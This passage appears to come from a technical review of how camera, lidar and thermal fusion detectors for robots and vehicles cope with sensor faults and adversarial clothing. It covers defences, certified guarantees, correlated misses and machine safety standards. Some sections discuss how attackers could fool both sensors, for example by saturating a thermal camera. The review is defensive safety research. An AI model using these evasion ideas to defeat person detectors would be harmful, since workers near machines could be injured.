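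The dataset's own score combines mAP with errors in position, size, speed and other properties. Averaged over all 16 disturbances, the models kept between 54.9% and 67.2% of their score on clean data. A higher clean score didn't guarantee better resilience. IS-Fusion had the highest, 74.0, and kept 62.1% of it, while CMT started at 72.9 and kept 67.2%.

The models lost little accuracy when 2 to 5 of the car's 6 cameras failed, when the cameras lost most of their frames, or when the lidar returned incomplete echoes. But accuracy fell substantially when camera failures and incomplete echoes occurred together, as we would expect if each sensor partly compensates for the other.

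Removing 8 to 20 of the lidar's beams greatly reduced the models' accuracy even with all cameras working, so the cameras couldn't fully replace the missing lidar data. Losing beams and cameras together was among the most damaging combinations. Camera failures had a small effect, perhaps partly because cameras add little accuracy to such models, as Cheng and colleagues found.

The two sensors can also fail together from a single cause. *MSC-Bench* simulates fog and snow in both the images and the lidar data, as well as timing errors between the two sensors. With either fog or timing errors, accuracy changed little at the first two severity levels and then dropped sharply at the third, when visibility was 50 metres or frozen frames were most frequent. Good results in light fog may therefore not hold in dense fog.

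Liu and colleagues report scores averaged over all types of road object, so the losses for pedestrians could be larger or smaller.

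## Which changes make fusion more robust?

Training a fused detector to cope with an attack on any one sensor has produced the largest gain so far. In a digital test, this training raised average precision for pedestrians under a camera attack from 10.7 to 73.9. The same detector reached 79.9 without an attack. Weighting sensors by image quality and repairing damaged features bring smaller gains, and their developers tested them only against accidental faults. None of the studies below tested a garment that fools both sensors, and existing mathematical guarantees cover only changes much smaller than a printed shirt.

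### Giving a bad sensor less weight

A fused detector with fixed weights relies on a blurred thermal image as much as on a sharp one. *TriNetra* instead calculates a reliability score for each thermal image and scales the thermal features by it:

*F* = *F*<sub>colour</sub> + *B*( *α* × *r* × *F*<sub>thermal</sub> )

Here *F*<sub>colour</sub> and *F*<sub>thermal</sub> are the features from the two cameras, *r* is the reliability score between 0 and 1, *α* is a learned constant, and *B* is a small block of layers that turns the thermal features into a correction. If *r* is 0, only the colour features remain.

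The score is the average of five measurements: contrast, sharpness, the share of pixels that are not saturated, the statistical dependence between the thermal and colour images, and alignment. On undamaged images these averaged 0.94, 0.87, 0.99, 0.12 and 1.00, which gives a score of 0.78. The calculation needs no training, so an operator can check why a score fell.

The developers blurred or saturated the thermal images as strongly as their test allowed. The detector reached an mAP of 43.6 with the measured score and 38.4 with the score fixed at 0.78. On undamaged images, the two versions were nearly equal (70.0 and 69.8). Most of the gain came from saturated images, where mAP rose from 28.1 to 36.8. For blurred images, it rose only from 48.3 to 49.8. Saturated images still had an average score of 0.53, so about half of the damaged signal got through.

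Misalignment hardly changes the score. Shifting the thermal image by 24 pixels lowered it only from 0.782 to 0.771, although much smaller shifts severely reduced another fused detector's accuracy. The test images were aligned in advance, so the system treated the alignment as perfect and never estimated the error. Removing three-quarters of the contrast also had little effect, leaving the score at 0.776, because the system stretches the contrast again before measuring it.

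The study didn't test attacks on the system. The score describes the whole image, so a few cold patches on one person would probably not change it much. An attacker could also saturate the thermal image with a heat source so that the system gives more weight to the colour camera, which a printed shirt can fool. The score doesn't trigger an alarm by itself, but the study reports precision only for undamaged images, so the effect on false detections is unclear.

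### Handling missing and damaged sensors

Giving a sensor less weight helps only if the rest of the network can work without it. BEVFusion-MIT, one of the camera-lidar models that Cheng and colleagues attacked, almost stops working when only its cameras remain. *SB-BEVFUSION* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) modifies the model to average the camera and lidar features when both are available, and to pass one sensor's features on unchanged when the other is missing. The team trained the later layers on a mixture of examples with both sensors, with lidar only and with cameras only.

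The table gives mAP on the nuScenes driving dataset. UniBEV is an earlier model that also aims to cope with missing sensors.

| Available sensors | BEVFusion-MIT | SB-BEVFusion | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.669 | 0.674 | 0.642 |
| Lidar only | 0.564 | 0.645 | 0.582 |
| Cameras only | 0.011 | 0.200 | 0.350 |

The new version loses little accuracy without cameras but still loses most of its accuracy without lidar. It helps much less when a sensor is damaged but still sends data. Averaged over 15 conditions, including fog, motion blur and misalignment, the dataset's detection score rose only from 0.527 to 0.532.

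The simplified network from the discussion of camera-lidar attacks shows why. It reports a person if the combined feature is above 0.5. If the camera is missing, SB-BEVFusion passes on the lidar feature of 1 and the network detects the person. If a pattern pushes the camera feature to −2, the average is (−2 + 1) / 2 = −0.5 and the network misses the person. The method works when the system detects that a sensor has failed, but an attacked camera appears to be working.

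Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Before You Fuse*, deal with sensors that are damaged but present. They leave the trained detector as it is and add small networks just before the layers that combine the sensors. For the camera, the correction is:

*C*′ = *C* + *γ* × *R*(*C*)

*C* is a camera feature, *R*(*C*) is the added network's correction, and *γ* is a learned scale. The scale starts at zero, so before training the modified detector is identical to the original. A similar step corrects the lidar features. Training adjusts only the added parts, using damaged inputs and the detector's usual training objective.

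The team tested 20 types of damage at five levels of severity on KITTI-C, a damaged version of a standard driving dataset. Average precision for cars rose from 73.65 to 77.01 on the damaged data and stayed at about 86 on undamaged data. It rose most in bad weather, from 34.56 to 54.70 in snow, from 41.99 to 62.17 in rain and from 45.08 to 60.26 in fog. The repair added 3.5 milliseconds per frame.

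On nuScenes the gain was much smaller. The team added the repair to MoME, a 2025 detector that sends each candidate object to a camera, lidar or combined branch. Under moderate damage, mAP rose from 62.23 to 63.23, but on undamaged data it fell from 71.19 to 70.65. The repair didn't help when the lidar data was missing entirely, with mAP falling slightly from 42.40 to 42.08.

Neither study tests attacks or reports separate results for pedestrians. An attacker who knows the repaired detector could include the added networks when optimising a pattern, so the results for snow and fog don't indicate how well the repair would resist clothing printed with such a pattern. There is also little evidence on false alarms. Thai and colleagues found one additional false detection and many more correctly detected cars in four example scenes, which are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

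### Training for the worst sensor

Researchers began training fused detectors to handle faults in any single sensor before most of the attacks in this reference existed. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (Kim and Ghosh, 2019) pointed out that ordinary training does not push a network to balance its reliance on different sensors.

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and a network adds 0.1 times the first reading to 0.9 times the second. The result is correct as long as both sensors work. But an error of 10 in the second sensor shifts the result by 9, while the same error in the first shifts it by 1. With equal weights, an error of 10 in either sensor would shift the result by 5. Training on undamaged data doesn't favor either set of weights, because both fit the data perfectly.

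Their training objective therefore considers whichever sensor causes the largest error:

minimise over *f*: max<sub>*i*</sub> *L*( *y*, *f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*i*</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub>) )

Here *f* is the fused detector, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub> are the data from the *n* sensors, *ε*<sub>*i*</sub> is a disturbance added to sensor *i* alone, *y* is the correct answer and *L* measures the error. At each such step, the program disturbs one sensor at a time, finds the disturbance that does the most harm and adjusts the network to handle it. It alternates these steps with training on undamaged data.

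Kim and Ghosh tested this on AVOD, the camera-lidar model that *Sensor Adversarial Traits* later attacked. The objective raised average precision for cars of moderate difficulty from 41.84 to 62.14 when random noise was added to whichever sensor harmed precision more. Training with noise in both sensors at once reached only 52.72, so it matters that the objective singles out one sensor. The objective also lowered average precision on undamaged data from 72.74 to 67.10. The experiments used random noise and missing data, not attacks.

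Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, replaced the random noise with an optimised attack. Their detector used three inputs from a driving dataset: a colour image, a depth map from lidar and a depth map from stereo cameras. They added a network that compares the features from all three and estimates how likely it is that each one is the odd one out, or that none is. The detector then combines four results:

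*z* = *o*<sub>1</sub> × *e*<sub>1</sub> + *o*<sub>2</sub> × *e*<sub>2</sub> + *o*<sub>3</sub> × *e*<sub>3</sub> + *o*<sub>4</sub> × *e*<sub>4</sub>

Each of *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e*<sub>3</sub> leaves out one input, *e*<sub>4</sub> uses all three, and *o*<sub>1</sub> to *o*<sub>4</sub> are the estimated probabilities. If the network estimates a 90% probability that the colour image is the odd one out, the result computed without it gets 90% of the weight.

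The table gives average precision for medium-difficulty pedestrians. The last row is for a separate model that the researchers trained without the attacked input, which shows what a perfect choice of inputs could achieve.

| Method | No attack | Attack on colour image | Attack on lidar depth | Attack on stereo depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mid fusion | 81.5 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Fusion layer by Kim and Ghosh, trained on attacks | 64.2 | 15.4 | 20.6 | 24.2 |
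| Learned weighting, trained on attacks | 74.7 | 54.2 | 45.7 | 47.4 |
| Odd-one-out network | 79.9 | 73.9 | 71.1 | 76.8 |
| Attacked input left out | – | 80.1 | 79.3 | 80.5 |

In the ordinary model, two intact inputs gave almost no protection against an attack on the third. The odd-one-out network recovered most of the lost performance, even though the attacker knew the complete defended model. The team had to retrain only about 3% of the detector because the networks that process each input stayed unchanged.

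The attacks were digital, however, and changed each value in the attacked input by at most 16 of 256 levels. A printed pattern changes fewer pixels but can change each one much more. Yang and colleagues leave attacks on several inputs at once to future work, and their defence needs at least three inputs. With only a colour and a thermal camera, comparing the two inputs can show that they are inconsistent but not which one is wrong.

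The three inputs are not fully independent either, because the stereo depth map is calculated from camera images. A pattern in front of the car appears in those images as well as in the colour image. If it disturbed both the colour image and the depth map, the lidar could seem faulty because it disagreed with them, though this would need a physical test.

The odd-one-out network correctly classified 96.2% of undamaged inputs. In the other 3.8%, it wrongly flagged one of the inputs as damaged. This does little harm inside the detector, since average precision for pedestrians was only 1.6 points lower than with ordinary fusion. But the errors would be a nuisance if the network were used to give warnings. If the same rate applied to whole frames, there would be a false warning about every 2.6 seconds at ten frames a second.

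More recently, MoME's developers also trained its branches to handle sensor failures, and Essl and colleagues trained their model on each sensor alone. This training prepares a detector for a sensor that stops working, but the 2022 results show that a sensor that supplies misleading data is much harder to handle.

### Checking one sensor against another

A system can also leave the detector alone and look for contradictions between sensors. Liu, Salzmann and Fua (2019), in *Using Depth for Pixel-Wise Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Crowd Counting*, tested this on networks that estimate how many people are in an image. Their network calculates two things from the same colour image: the density of the crowd and the distance at each pixel. Both results depend on the same features, so an attack that changes the density usually disturbs the distances too. The system compares the predicted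 distances with a reference, which can come from a depth sensor:

error at pixel *j* = | *Z*<sub>predicted</sub>(*j*) − *Z*<sub>reference</sub>(*j*) | / *Z*<sub>reference</sub>(*j*)

If the depth sensor measures 5 metres and the network predicts 7, the error is 2/5, or 40%. The system flags every pixel whose error exceeds a threshold.

In an image of 51 people, the attack lowered the estimated count from 51.8 to 18.1. On the largest dataset, it raised the average counting error from 4.3 people to 64.6. The team altered a quarter of each image and measured how well the flagged area matched the altered area by dividing their overlap by the total area they covered. The score was 0.58, compared with 0.20 for flagging half the pixels at random.

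They then tested attackers who knew about the check and tried to leave the predicted distances unchanged. This lowered the match to 0.45. Attackers who put much more emphasis on hiding lowered it to 0.30, but the counting error they caused fell to 14.8 people. The check therefore forced attackers to choose between a strong attack and a hidden one, though even the weaker attack more than tripled the normal error.

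Liu and colleagues don't report how often the check flags unaltered images. Some false flags are unavoidable, because the threshold is only 5% of the largest error in the training data. The check would also need to be tested on a person detector, because the attacks here were digital and altered a quarter of the image, whereas a shirt covers only a small part.

Comparing the finished detections of two sensors is simpler, but ordinary misses then cause many of the alarms. If a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 10% of people independently, they will disagree about 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of people even without an attack. The rate could be much higher at night, because the camera would miss more people and a sensor that works well in the dark would still detect most of them.

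Frequent false alarms are a practical problem, as they are with the colour-and-depth anomaly detector by Zheng and colleagues. A robot that slows down after every alarm may be safe, but its operators will be tempted to make the check less sensitive.

### When both sensors are wrong together

Disagreement between sensors can reveal an attack on one of them, but agreement is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because an attack on both sensors can also produce it.

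Suppose a person is present in 10% of images, and neither of two detectors ever gives a false alarm. Each misses 10% of people independently, so both miss the same person 1% of the time. If both report nobody, the probability that someone is there anyway is:

(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that anyone who appears is wearing clothing that makes both detectors miss them half the time, which is within the range that the physical tests of visible-thermal clothing allow. The probability becomes:

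(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3%

When both outputs are empty, a person is now almost fifty times as likely to be present. The outputs don't show which of the two calculations applies, and checking for disagreement between the detectors doesn't help, because their outputs match.

Liu and colleagues also considered an attacker who tampers with the reference depth. If the sensor is fixed in place, the system can record the smallest and largest distance it has measured at each pixel and flag any value outside that range. This check correctly identified more than 90% of pixels, even when the false values were off by only 1% of the average distance.

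But a false distance within the recorded range would pass this check. If the false lidar points in the attack by Hau and colleagues coincided with the wall behind the pedestrian, the sensor would have often measured those distances before. If a printed shirt also caused the camera to miss the person, the camera and depth data would both indicate an empty room.

### What the guarantees cover

Each defence so far has been shown to work only against the attacks it was tested on. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the result, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

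*MMCert* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) proves such a limit for models with several inputs. In one test, the model labels each pixel of a street scene as road or not road, using a colour image and a depth image of 465,750 pixels each. The defence keeps 9,000 random colour pixels and 1,000 random depth pixels, blanks out the rest and runs the model. It repeats this 100 times and gives each pixel its most common label. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most of the random samples contain none of them.

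Leaving out a small rounding term, the guarantee for changed pixels holds if:

*q* ≥ 1 − (*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) / 2

Here *q* is the probability that a sample contains no altered pixel, *p*<sub>A</sub> is a lower bound on how often the winning label appears, and *p*<sub>B</sub> is an upper bound for the runner-up. In the best case, *p*<sub>A</sub> is 1 and *p*<sub>B</sub> is 0, so *q* has to be at least one half. If the attacker alters *r* pixels in each image, then:

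*q* ≈ (1 − 9,000/465,750)<sup>*r*</sup> × (1 − 1,000/465,750)<sup>*r*</sup> ≈ 0.979<sup>*r*</sup>

This reaches one half at about 32 pixels, so with these settings the guarantee can't cover more pixels than that in each image. The real limit is lower because 100 samples can't establish that *p*<sub>A</sub> is exactly 1.

A printed shirt covers far more pixels. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a printed area 50 centimetres wide and 60 centimetres high covers about 30 × 36 = 1,080 pixels at 10 metres. It would shrink to 32 pixels only at almost 60 metres, where a detector would have trouble finding the person anyway.

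Wang and colleagues also tested a model that recognises emotions from video and sound. When an attacker could change 8 of the 108 video frames and 8 of the 79,380 audio frames, the defence guaranteed a correct answer for more than 40% of the clips. With 10 of each, it guaranteed none. Neither test involves finding people. The method also leaves a pixel without a label if the votes are too close. A robot would need a rule for unlabelled areas, and stopping for all of them could often be unnecessary.

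*COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the problem because it certifies camera-lidar object detectors. The attacker can turn the car in front or change its distance, which alters the image and the lidar data together. The goal is to prove that the detector's confidence stays above a threshold for every angle or distance in a given range.

The method adds random noise to both inputs many times and uses the median confidence. It does this for a series of closely spaced angles and then calculates how much the result could change between them. The calculation depends on:

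*D* = √( *M*<sub>x</sub>² / *σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *M*<sub>p</sub>² / *σ*<sub>p</sub>² )

*M*<sub>x</sub> and *M*<sub>p</sub> are upper limits on how far the image and the lidar data at any angle can differ from those at the nearest tested angle, and *σ*<sub>x</sub> and *σ*<sub>p</sub> are the strengths of the added noise. If *D* is 0.5, the median at an untested angle can't be lower than the lowest 31st percentile among the tested angles. If that percentile is above the threshold, the detector is guaranteed to report the car, subject to a small statistical error and an assumption about closely spaced angles that the researchers checked by experiment.

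In a driving simulator, the best certified detection rate for rotation was 100%, 25.19 percentage points higher than with a single sensor. This is some of the best evidence that a second sensor can improve the worst case as well as the average. But the tests included no people, and the guarantee doesn't cover patterns on the car's surface because the attacker can only move the car.

Neither guarantee therefore covers a person detector faced with a worn pattern. A proof that did would have to hold for any change within a torso-sized area in both sensors' data at once. This might be easier to prove than protection against changes to the same number of scattered pixels, because a shirt's pixels are next to one another. But if the pattern covers most of what both sensors record of someone, too little may remain for any detector to find the person.

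## How much safety credit can two sensors earn near a robot?

Two sensors can make a robot much safer if they rarely miss the same person and the robot stops when either one detects someone. If each sensor misses 5% of people, the pair could miss anywhere from none to 5%, depending on how often the misses coincide. Safety standards for machines give credit for a second sensor, but the designer has to account for causes that could make both fail together. Many industrial machines rely on a simpler sensor that stops the machine when anything is in a zone, without needing to recognise a person.

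### How often both sensors miss

Suppose a robot has two independent channels, a camera detector and a thermal detector, with miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>. Let *M*<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the camera detector misses a person and 0 if it finds them, and let *M*<sub>2</sub> do the same for the thermal detector. Both miss when *M*<sub>1</sub> × *M*<sub>2</sub> is 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of this product. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together:

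P(both miss) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> + Cov(*M*<sub>1</sub>, *M*<sub>2</sub>)

The correlation *r* is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), so:

P(both miss) = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> + *r* × √( *p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) )

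If each sensor misses 5% of people, this is 0.0025 + *r* × 0.0475. The table gives the percentage of people the robot would miss under two rules.

| Correlation of misses | Stop if either detects a person | Stop only if both do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.25 | 9.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | 9.51 |
| 0.2 | 1.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.6 | 3.10 | 6.90 |
| 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes the joint miss rate almost five times as high as independence would, and the effect grows as detectors improve. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, simplify the formula for small, equal miss rates to about *r* × *p* + *p*<sup>2</sup>, where *r* is the correlation and *p* is each detector's miss rate. If each detector misses one person in 1,000, two independent detectors both miss one in a million, while two with a correlation of 0.2 both miss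 about one in 5,000.

Two detectors that share no parts can still miss the same person, because some people are harder to detect than others. Suppose shelves half hide one person in ten, and each detector misses 41% of these people and 1% of everyone else, or 5% of all people. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both detectors miss the same 1.7% of people, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3 between their misses.

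Two sensors can also complement each other. If the camera detector misses 9% of people at night and 1% by day, the thermal detector does the opposite, and their misses are independent within each period, the pair misses 0.09% of people. When half the encounters are at night, each detector misses 5% on average, so misses that were independent overall would give a higher rate of 0.25%.

### The price in false stops

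Stopping when either detector reports a person causes more false stops. Suppose each detector wrongly reports a person in 1% of checks on an empty area, and the robot makes 1,000 such checks a day. One detector alone would cause 10 false stops a day. With two detectors and independent false alarms, the robot would stop about 20 times a day if either is enough, but only once in ten days if both must agree. However, the table shows that requiring agreement would miss nearly twice as many people as using a single detector.

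A third detector allows a compromise, in which the robot stops if at least two of the three report a person. At the same error rates, and if errors are independent, this rule would miss 0.73% of people and cause about one false stop every three days. An attacker would have to fool two detectors instead of one or all three. Gottschalk and colleagues warn that a system that reacts to any one of five networks could produce too many false detections to be practical.

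### How strongly misses are correlated

Many calculations assume that sensors make errors independently. *On Generalized Optimal Hard Decision Fusion* (2017), for example, multiplies the probabilities of the sensors' yes-or-no decisions. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) makes the same assumption for driverless freight trains. A single detection module has a 0.16% to 0.5% chance of overlooking an obstacle. The train carries three such modules and brakes as soon as they disagree, so it fails to react only if all three miss the obstacle. If each had a 0.5% chance of missing it and their errors were independent, the chance of all three missing it would be one in 8 million.

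The rail study treats its modules as independent because their training and software differ. Experiments by Gottschalk and colleagues suggest that these differences may not make the modules' errors independent. They trained pairs of networks to classify handwritten letters or small photographs and measured how strongly their errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had the same training data, and changing the network's design made almost no difference. Separate training data lowered it to about 0.58 for letters and 0.65 for photographs. If two of the rail modules had a correlation of 0.6, they would both miss the same obstacle about 0.3% of the time, instead of the 0.0025% expected if they were independent.

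Giving the networks different views helped more. In another test, each of five networks saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were still wrong at once about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% expected from their individual error rates if the errors had been independent.

These were small networks doing a simple task, and they differed in viewing angle rather than sensor type. The errors of a camera and a thermal detector could be much less correlated, but a designer who wants credit for a lower correlation has to measure it, which takes a lot of data. If a system misses nobody in *N* independent encounters, its miss rate is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. Showing a joint miss rate below one in a million therefore takes about 3 million encounters. If the designer already knew that the two channels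 were independent, about 3,700 encounters for each would be enough, because each would only need a miss rate below one in 1,000. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving the correlation is low enough takes roughly as much data as testing the whole system directly.

### When an attacker chooses the correlation

A correlation measured on ordinary people says little about an attack, because the attacker wants both detectors to miss at the same moment and can design for that. Whatever the correlation, the joint miss rate has to lie within these bounds:

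max(0, *p*<sub>1</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub> − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(*p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>)

Two detectors can't both miss more often than the better one does. If their miss rates add up to more than 100%, they must sometimes both miss.

In physical tests of the visible-thermal clothing by Zhu and colleagues, the two detectors missed 61.2% and 64.4% of wearers. These bounds put the share missed by both between 25.6% and 61.2%, or at 39.4% if the misses were independent. If both detectors had to detect a person before a robot stopped, it would have missed between 64.4% and 100% of wearers.

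The same detectors missed 9.4% and 11.6% of people in ordinary clothes. A designer who assumed their misses were independent would expect both to miss 1.1% of workers. The clothing raises the joint miss rate to at least 25.6%, more than twenty times as high. But few workers have a reason to hide from a robot, so joint misses in a factory probably have accidental causes more often, such as equipment half hiding a person.

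### Why a fusion network is one channel

An early- or mid-fusion network produces only one score for each person, so it has no separate miss rates to combine with the formula above. A gap in its training data or a software error can make it miss someone whom every sensor recorded clearly. According to Gottschalk and colleagues, testers can only evaluate such a network as a whole, so it doesn't offer the large reduction in test data that independent channels could.

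A fusion network can still have a lower miss rate than a single-sensor detector, and its designer can claim whatever rate the tests support, but no additional credit for redundancy within the network.

Two separate detectors are not always two full channels either, because they may share hardware. If both run on the same computer and it freezes, neither will report anyone. A shared power supply can fail, or a forklift can knock a shared mount out of position. A better arrangement could use the fusion network as one channel and, as the other, a simple distance sensor with its own electronics and its own connection to the robot's brakes.

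### What safety standards credit

Machine builders rate the reliability of a safety function, such as stopping a robot when someone approaches. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 61508 uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. PL d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows an average of one dangerous failure in 1 million to 10 million hours. In a chart from the safety equipment maker Pilz, functions that protect against death or the loss of an eye or arm range from PL b to PL e, depending on the other risk factors.

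According to Phoenix Contact's *Safety of machinery standards*, a designer determines the performance level from four things:

- the category, which describes the structure of the system
- the mean time until a component fails dangerously
- diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system's own checks detect
- a points score for measures against common-cause failure

Texas Instruments (2025), in a safety concept for industrial radar, describes Category 2 as one channel with diagnostics and Category 3 as two channels with diagnostics. It considers a single radar, two radars side by side, and two radars in different places. Two identical radars are redundant because either can do the job, but they may fail for the same reason. Diversity means doing the job in different ways, for example with a radar and a laser scanner.

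Engineers describe common-cause failures with the beta factor, *β*. It is the share of one channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other:

rate of common-cause failures = *β* × *λ*

Suppose each channel's rate of dangerous failures, *λ*, is one in 100,000 hours, and an inspection every 100 hours finds any failure. Two unrelated failures would then disable both channels about once in 100 million hours. With a beta factor of 2%, a common cause would disable both about once in 5 million hours, 20 times as often. Reducing common causes therefore improves safety more than making each channel slightly more reliable. A camera and a lidar fail at different rates, which complicates the calculation. A draft third part of ISO 13849 provides formulas for such unequal pairs.

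When misses are rare, the joint miss rate is about *r* × *p*, so the correlation *r* plays almost the same role as *β*. But designers estimate *β* for parts that fail from causes such as overheating or electrical interference. A learned detector can miss a person while every part works, and it may miss the next person in the same situation too. A good score for common-cause failure is therefore not evidence that two detectors rarely miss the same person.

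The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) points out in *Safety of machinery* (2019), its technical specification IEC TS 62998-1, that the general standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect its target in difficult conditions. It therefore sets performance classes for sensors that protect people. In *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D Lidar*, slides from the sensor maker SICK, Nehrkorn and Glieden (2019) show that class D corresponds to PL d and SIL 2.

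The specification also covers combined sensors. Whoever combines them has to consider the whole system's detection capability, monitored zone, response time and the effects of the environment, and then verify the system. A table limits the performance class a pair of sensors can reach, so a designer can't reach a higher class just by multiplying their miss rates.

Neither thermal sensors nor learned detectors are excluded. A companion document, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), includes guidance on mid-infrared sensors and on algorithms developed from training data. It also lists typical reflectance ranges for skin and clothing, so that manufacturers can test sensors on realistic materials. An adversarial shirt could stay within those ranges, because it fools the detector with its arrangement of colours rather than with unusually dark or bright fabric.

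A full international standard is due to replace the 2019 specification. IEC's draft *Safety of machinery* (2026) still limits the class of two combined sensors and adds requirements for hazards from security vulnerabilities. National committees had until May 2026 to vote on it, and publication is scheduled for September 2027. Adversarial clothing could be a difficult case for the new requirements because it exploits a weakness in the detector without access to the system.

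### Sensors that stop for anything

A safety laser scanner sweeps a laser across a flat plane, measures the distance to the nearest surface in each direction, and stops the machine if anything is inside a programmed zone. It doesn't have to recognise people, so it has no learned detector for a printed pattern to fool. The person only has to reflect enough light back to the scanner, although the dark or shiny surfaces and laser attacks described earlier can still cause problems.

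Safety scanners were long certified only for indoor use. In 2019, the certification company TÜV Rheinland certified SICK's outdoorScan3 under IEC TS 62998, making it the first safety laser scanner certified for outdoor use, according to Process Online's *First certification of a safety laser scanner for outdoor use* (2019). Operators use it on airport passenger bridges and driverless factory vehicles. Outdoor scanners also have to work reliably in fog, rain and snow, and manufacturers previously had no easy way to demonstrate this, according to PresseBox's *New test basis for outdoor applications*.

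SICK rates the outdoorScan3, which monitors a plane, at PL d. Other sensors monitor a volume. SICK's safeVisionary2, a 3D time-of-flight camera, is rated PL c, and Inxpect sells safety radars rated PL d. These ratings apply to detecting objects or movement in a zone, not to recognising people.

Zone sensors have blind areas too. A scanner mounted 20 centimetres above the floor detects a worker's legs but not a hand that reaches over its scanning plane towards the robot. If the hand can be 80 centimetres ahead of the legs, the designer has to extend the zone by that distance. The plane can also pass above someone lying on the floor, and a pallet can block the scanner's view of a person. A 3D camera or a second scanner can cover some of these areas.

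The main practical drawback of a zone sensor is that it can't tell a person from a pallet, so the machine stops for both, and sometimes for dust or heavy rain. A factory that needs to move pallets through the zone has to shrink the zone or switch it off while they pass, which may leave people unprotected.

The effect of adding a learned detector to recognise pallets depends on what the detector is allowed to do. Suppose the scanner finds everyone and the detector misses 5% of people. If the detector can cancel a stop whenever it detects no person, the robot will fail to stop for 5% of people, the same as with the detector alone. If the detector can only add stops or slow the robot earlier, its misses do no harm as long as the scanner works.

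### Learned detectors in robot workplaces

Researchers have also built systems that depend on recognising people. Arora, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), in *Using 3-D LiDAR Data for Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, recorded 17 participants assembling parts next to a robot arm. A YOLOv9 detector found the person in images made from lidar data, and the system then calculated the person's distance and slowed or stopped the robot. It used this formula for the minimum safe distance:

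*S* = *v*<sub>h</sub> × (*t*<sub>r</sub> + *t*<sub>s</sub>) + *v*<sub>r</sub> × *t*<sub>r</sub> + *C* + *Z*<sub>s</sub> + *Z*<sub>r</sub>

Here *v*<sub>h</sub> and *v*<sub>r</sub> are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *t*<sub>r</sub> is the system's reaction time and *t*<sub>s</sub> is the robot's stopping time. *C* is the distance a person can intrude before the sensor detects them, and *Z*<sub>s</sub> and *Z*<sub>r</sub> allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

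Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.4. If the three allowances add up to 35 centimetres, the safe distance is 1.25 metres. The formula allows for an error in the person's position, but not for a detector that fails to report the person at all. The lidar made 20 scans a second, so if the detector missed the person for ten scans in a row, or half a second, the gap would shrink by 1.3 metres, which is more than the safe distance.

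One version of the detector used reflectivity images, which show how strongly surfaces reflect the laser, and another combined these with two other kinds of lidar image. The combined version performed about 1% better but was less confident in its detections. An infrared pattern on clothing could show up in reflectivity images, so this detector may lack some of the protection that a purely distance-based one has. Arora and colleagues tested varied clothing and reflective vests, but not adversarial patterns.

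### Why 97% accuracy is not a safety level

*A Cost-Effective Thermal Imaging Safety Sensor for Industry 5.0 and Collaborative Robotics* (Barros, Fraga-Lamas and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype, built for about 200 euros, that is meant to switch machines into a safe mode when people are near. It uses two methods instead of a learned detector. One compares successive thermal images to find movement, and the other looks for a quarter of the image that is much warmer than the average. Together they were 97% accurate in a research laboratory.

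That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because 1,057 of the 1,114 test images contained people. A device that always reported a person would have been 94.9% accurate. The prototype missed people in 17 of the 1,057 images (1.6%) and gave false alarms in 16 of the 57 empty ones (28%). If half the images had been empty, accuracy would have been about 85% at the same error rates.

The results also don't fit the paper's stop rule, which counts a detection by either method as a detection. The movement method alone gave 44 false alarms, so the combination should have given at least 44, but it gave 16. Both methods also use the same camera, so if it fails, neither can detect anyone.

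The test used recorded images, and Barros and colleagues leave component failures to future work. But a safety level depends on those failures and on how reliably the whole system stops the machine in the conditions it will face. Nehrkorn and Glieden give an example of a class B sensor, two classes below D, whose distance measurements must stay within their stated uncertainty more than 99.999% of the time. The two percentages measure different things, but the gap shows how much stricter safety requirements are. Even with no misses, a test on 1,057 independent images could only show that the miss rate was below about 0.3%.

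Engineers also have to convert a per-image miss rate into the chance of missing a person during a whole encounter. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) makes a similar conversion for a system that detects signs while an aircraft taxis. The system must miss a sign in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations, and it confirms a sign only after enough detections in a series of images.

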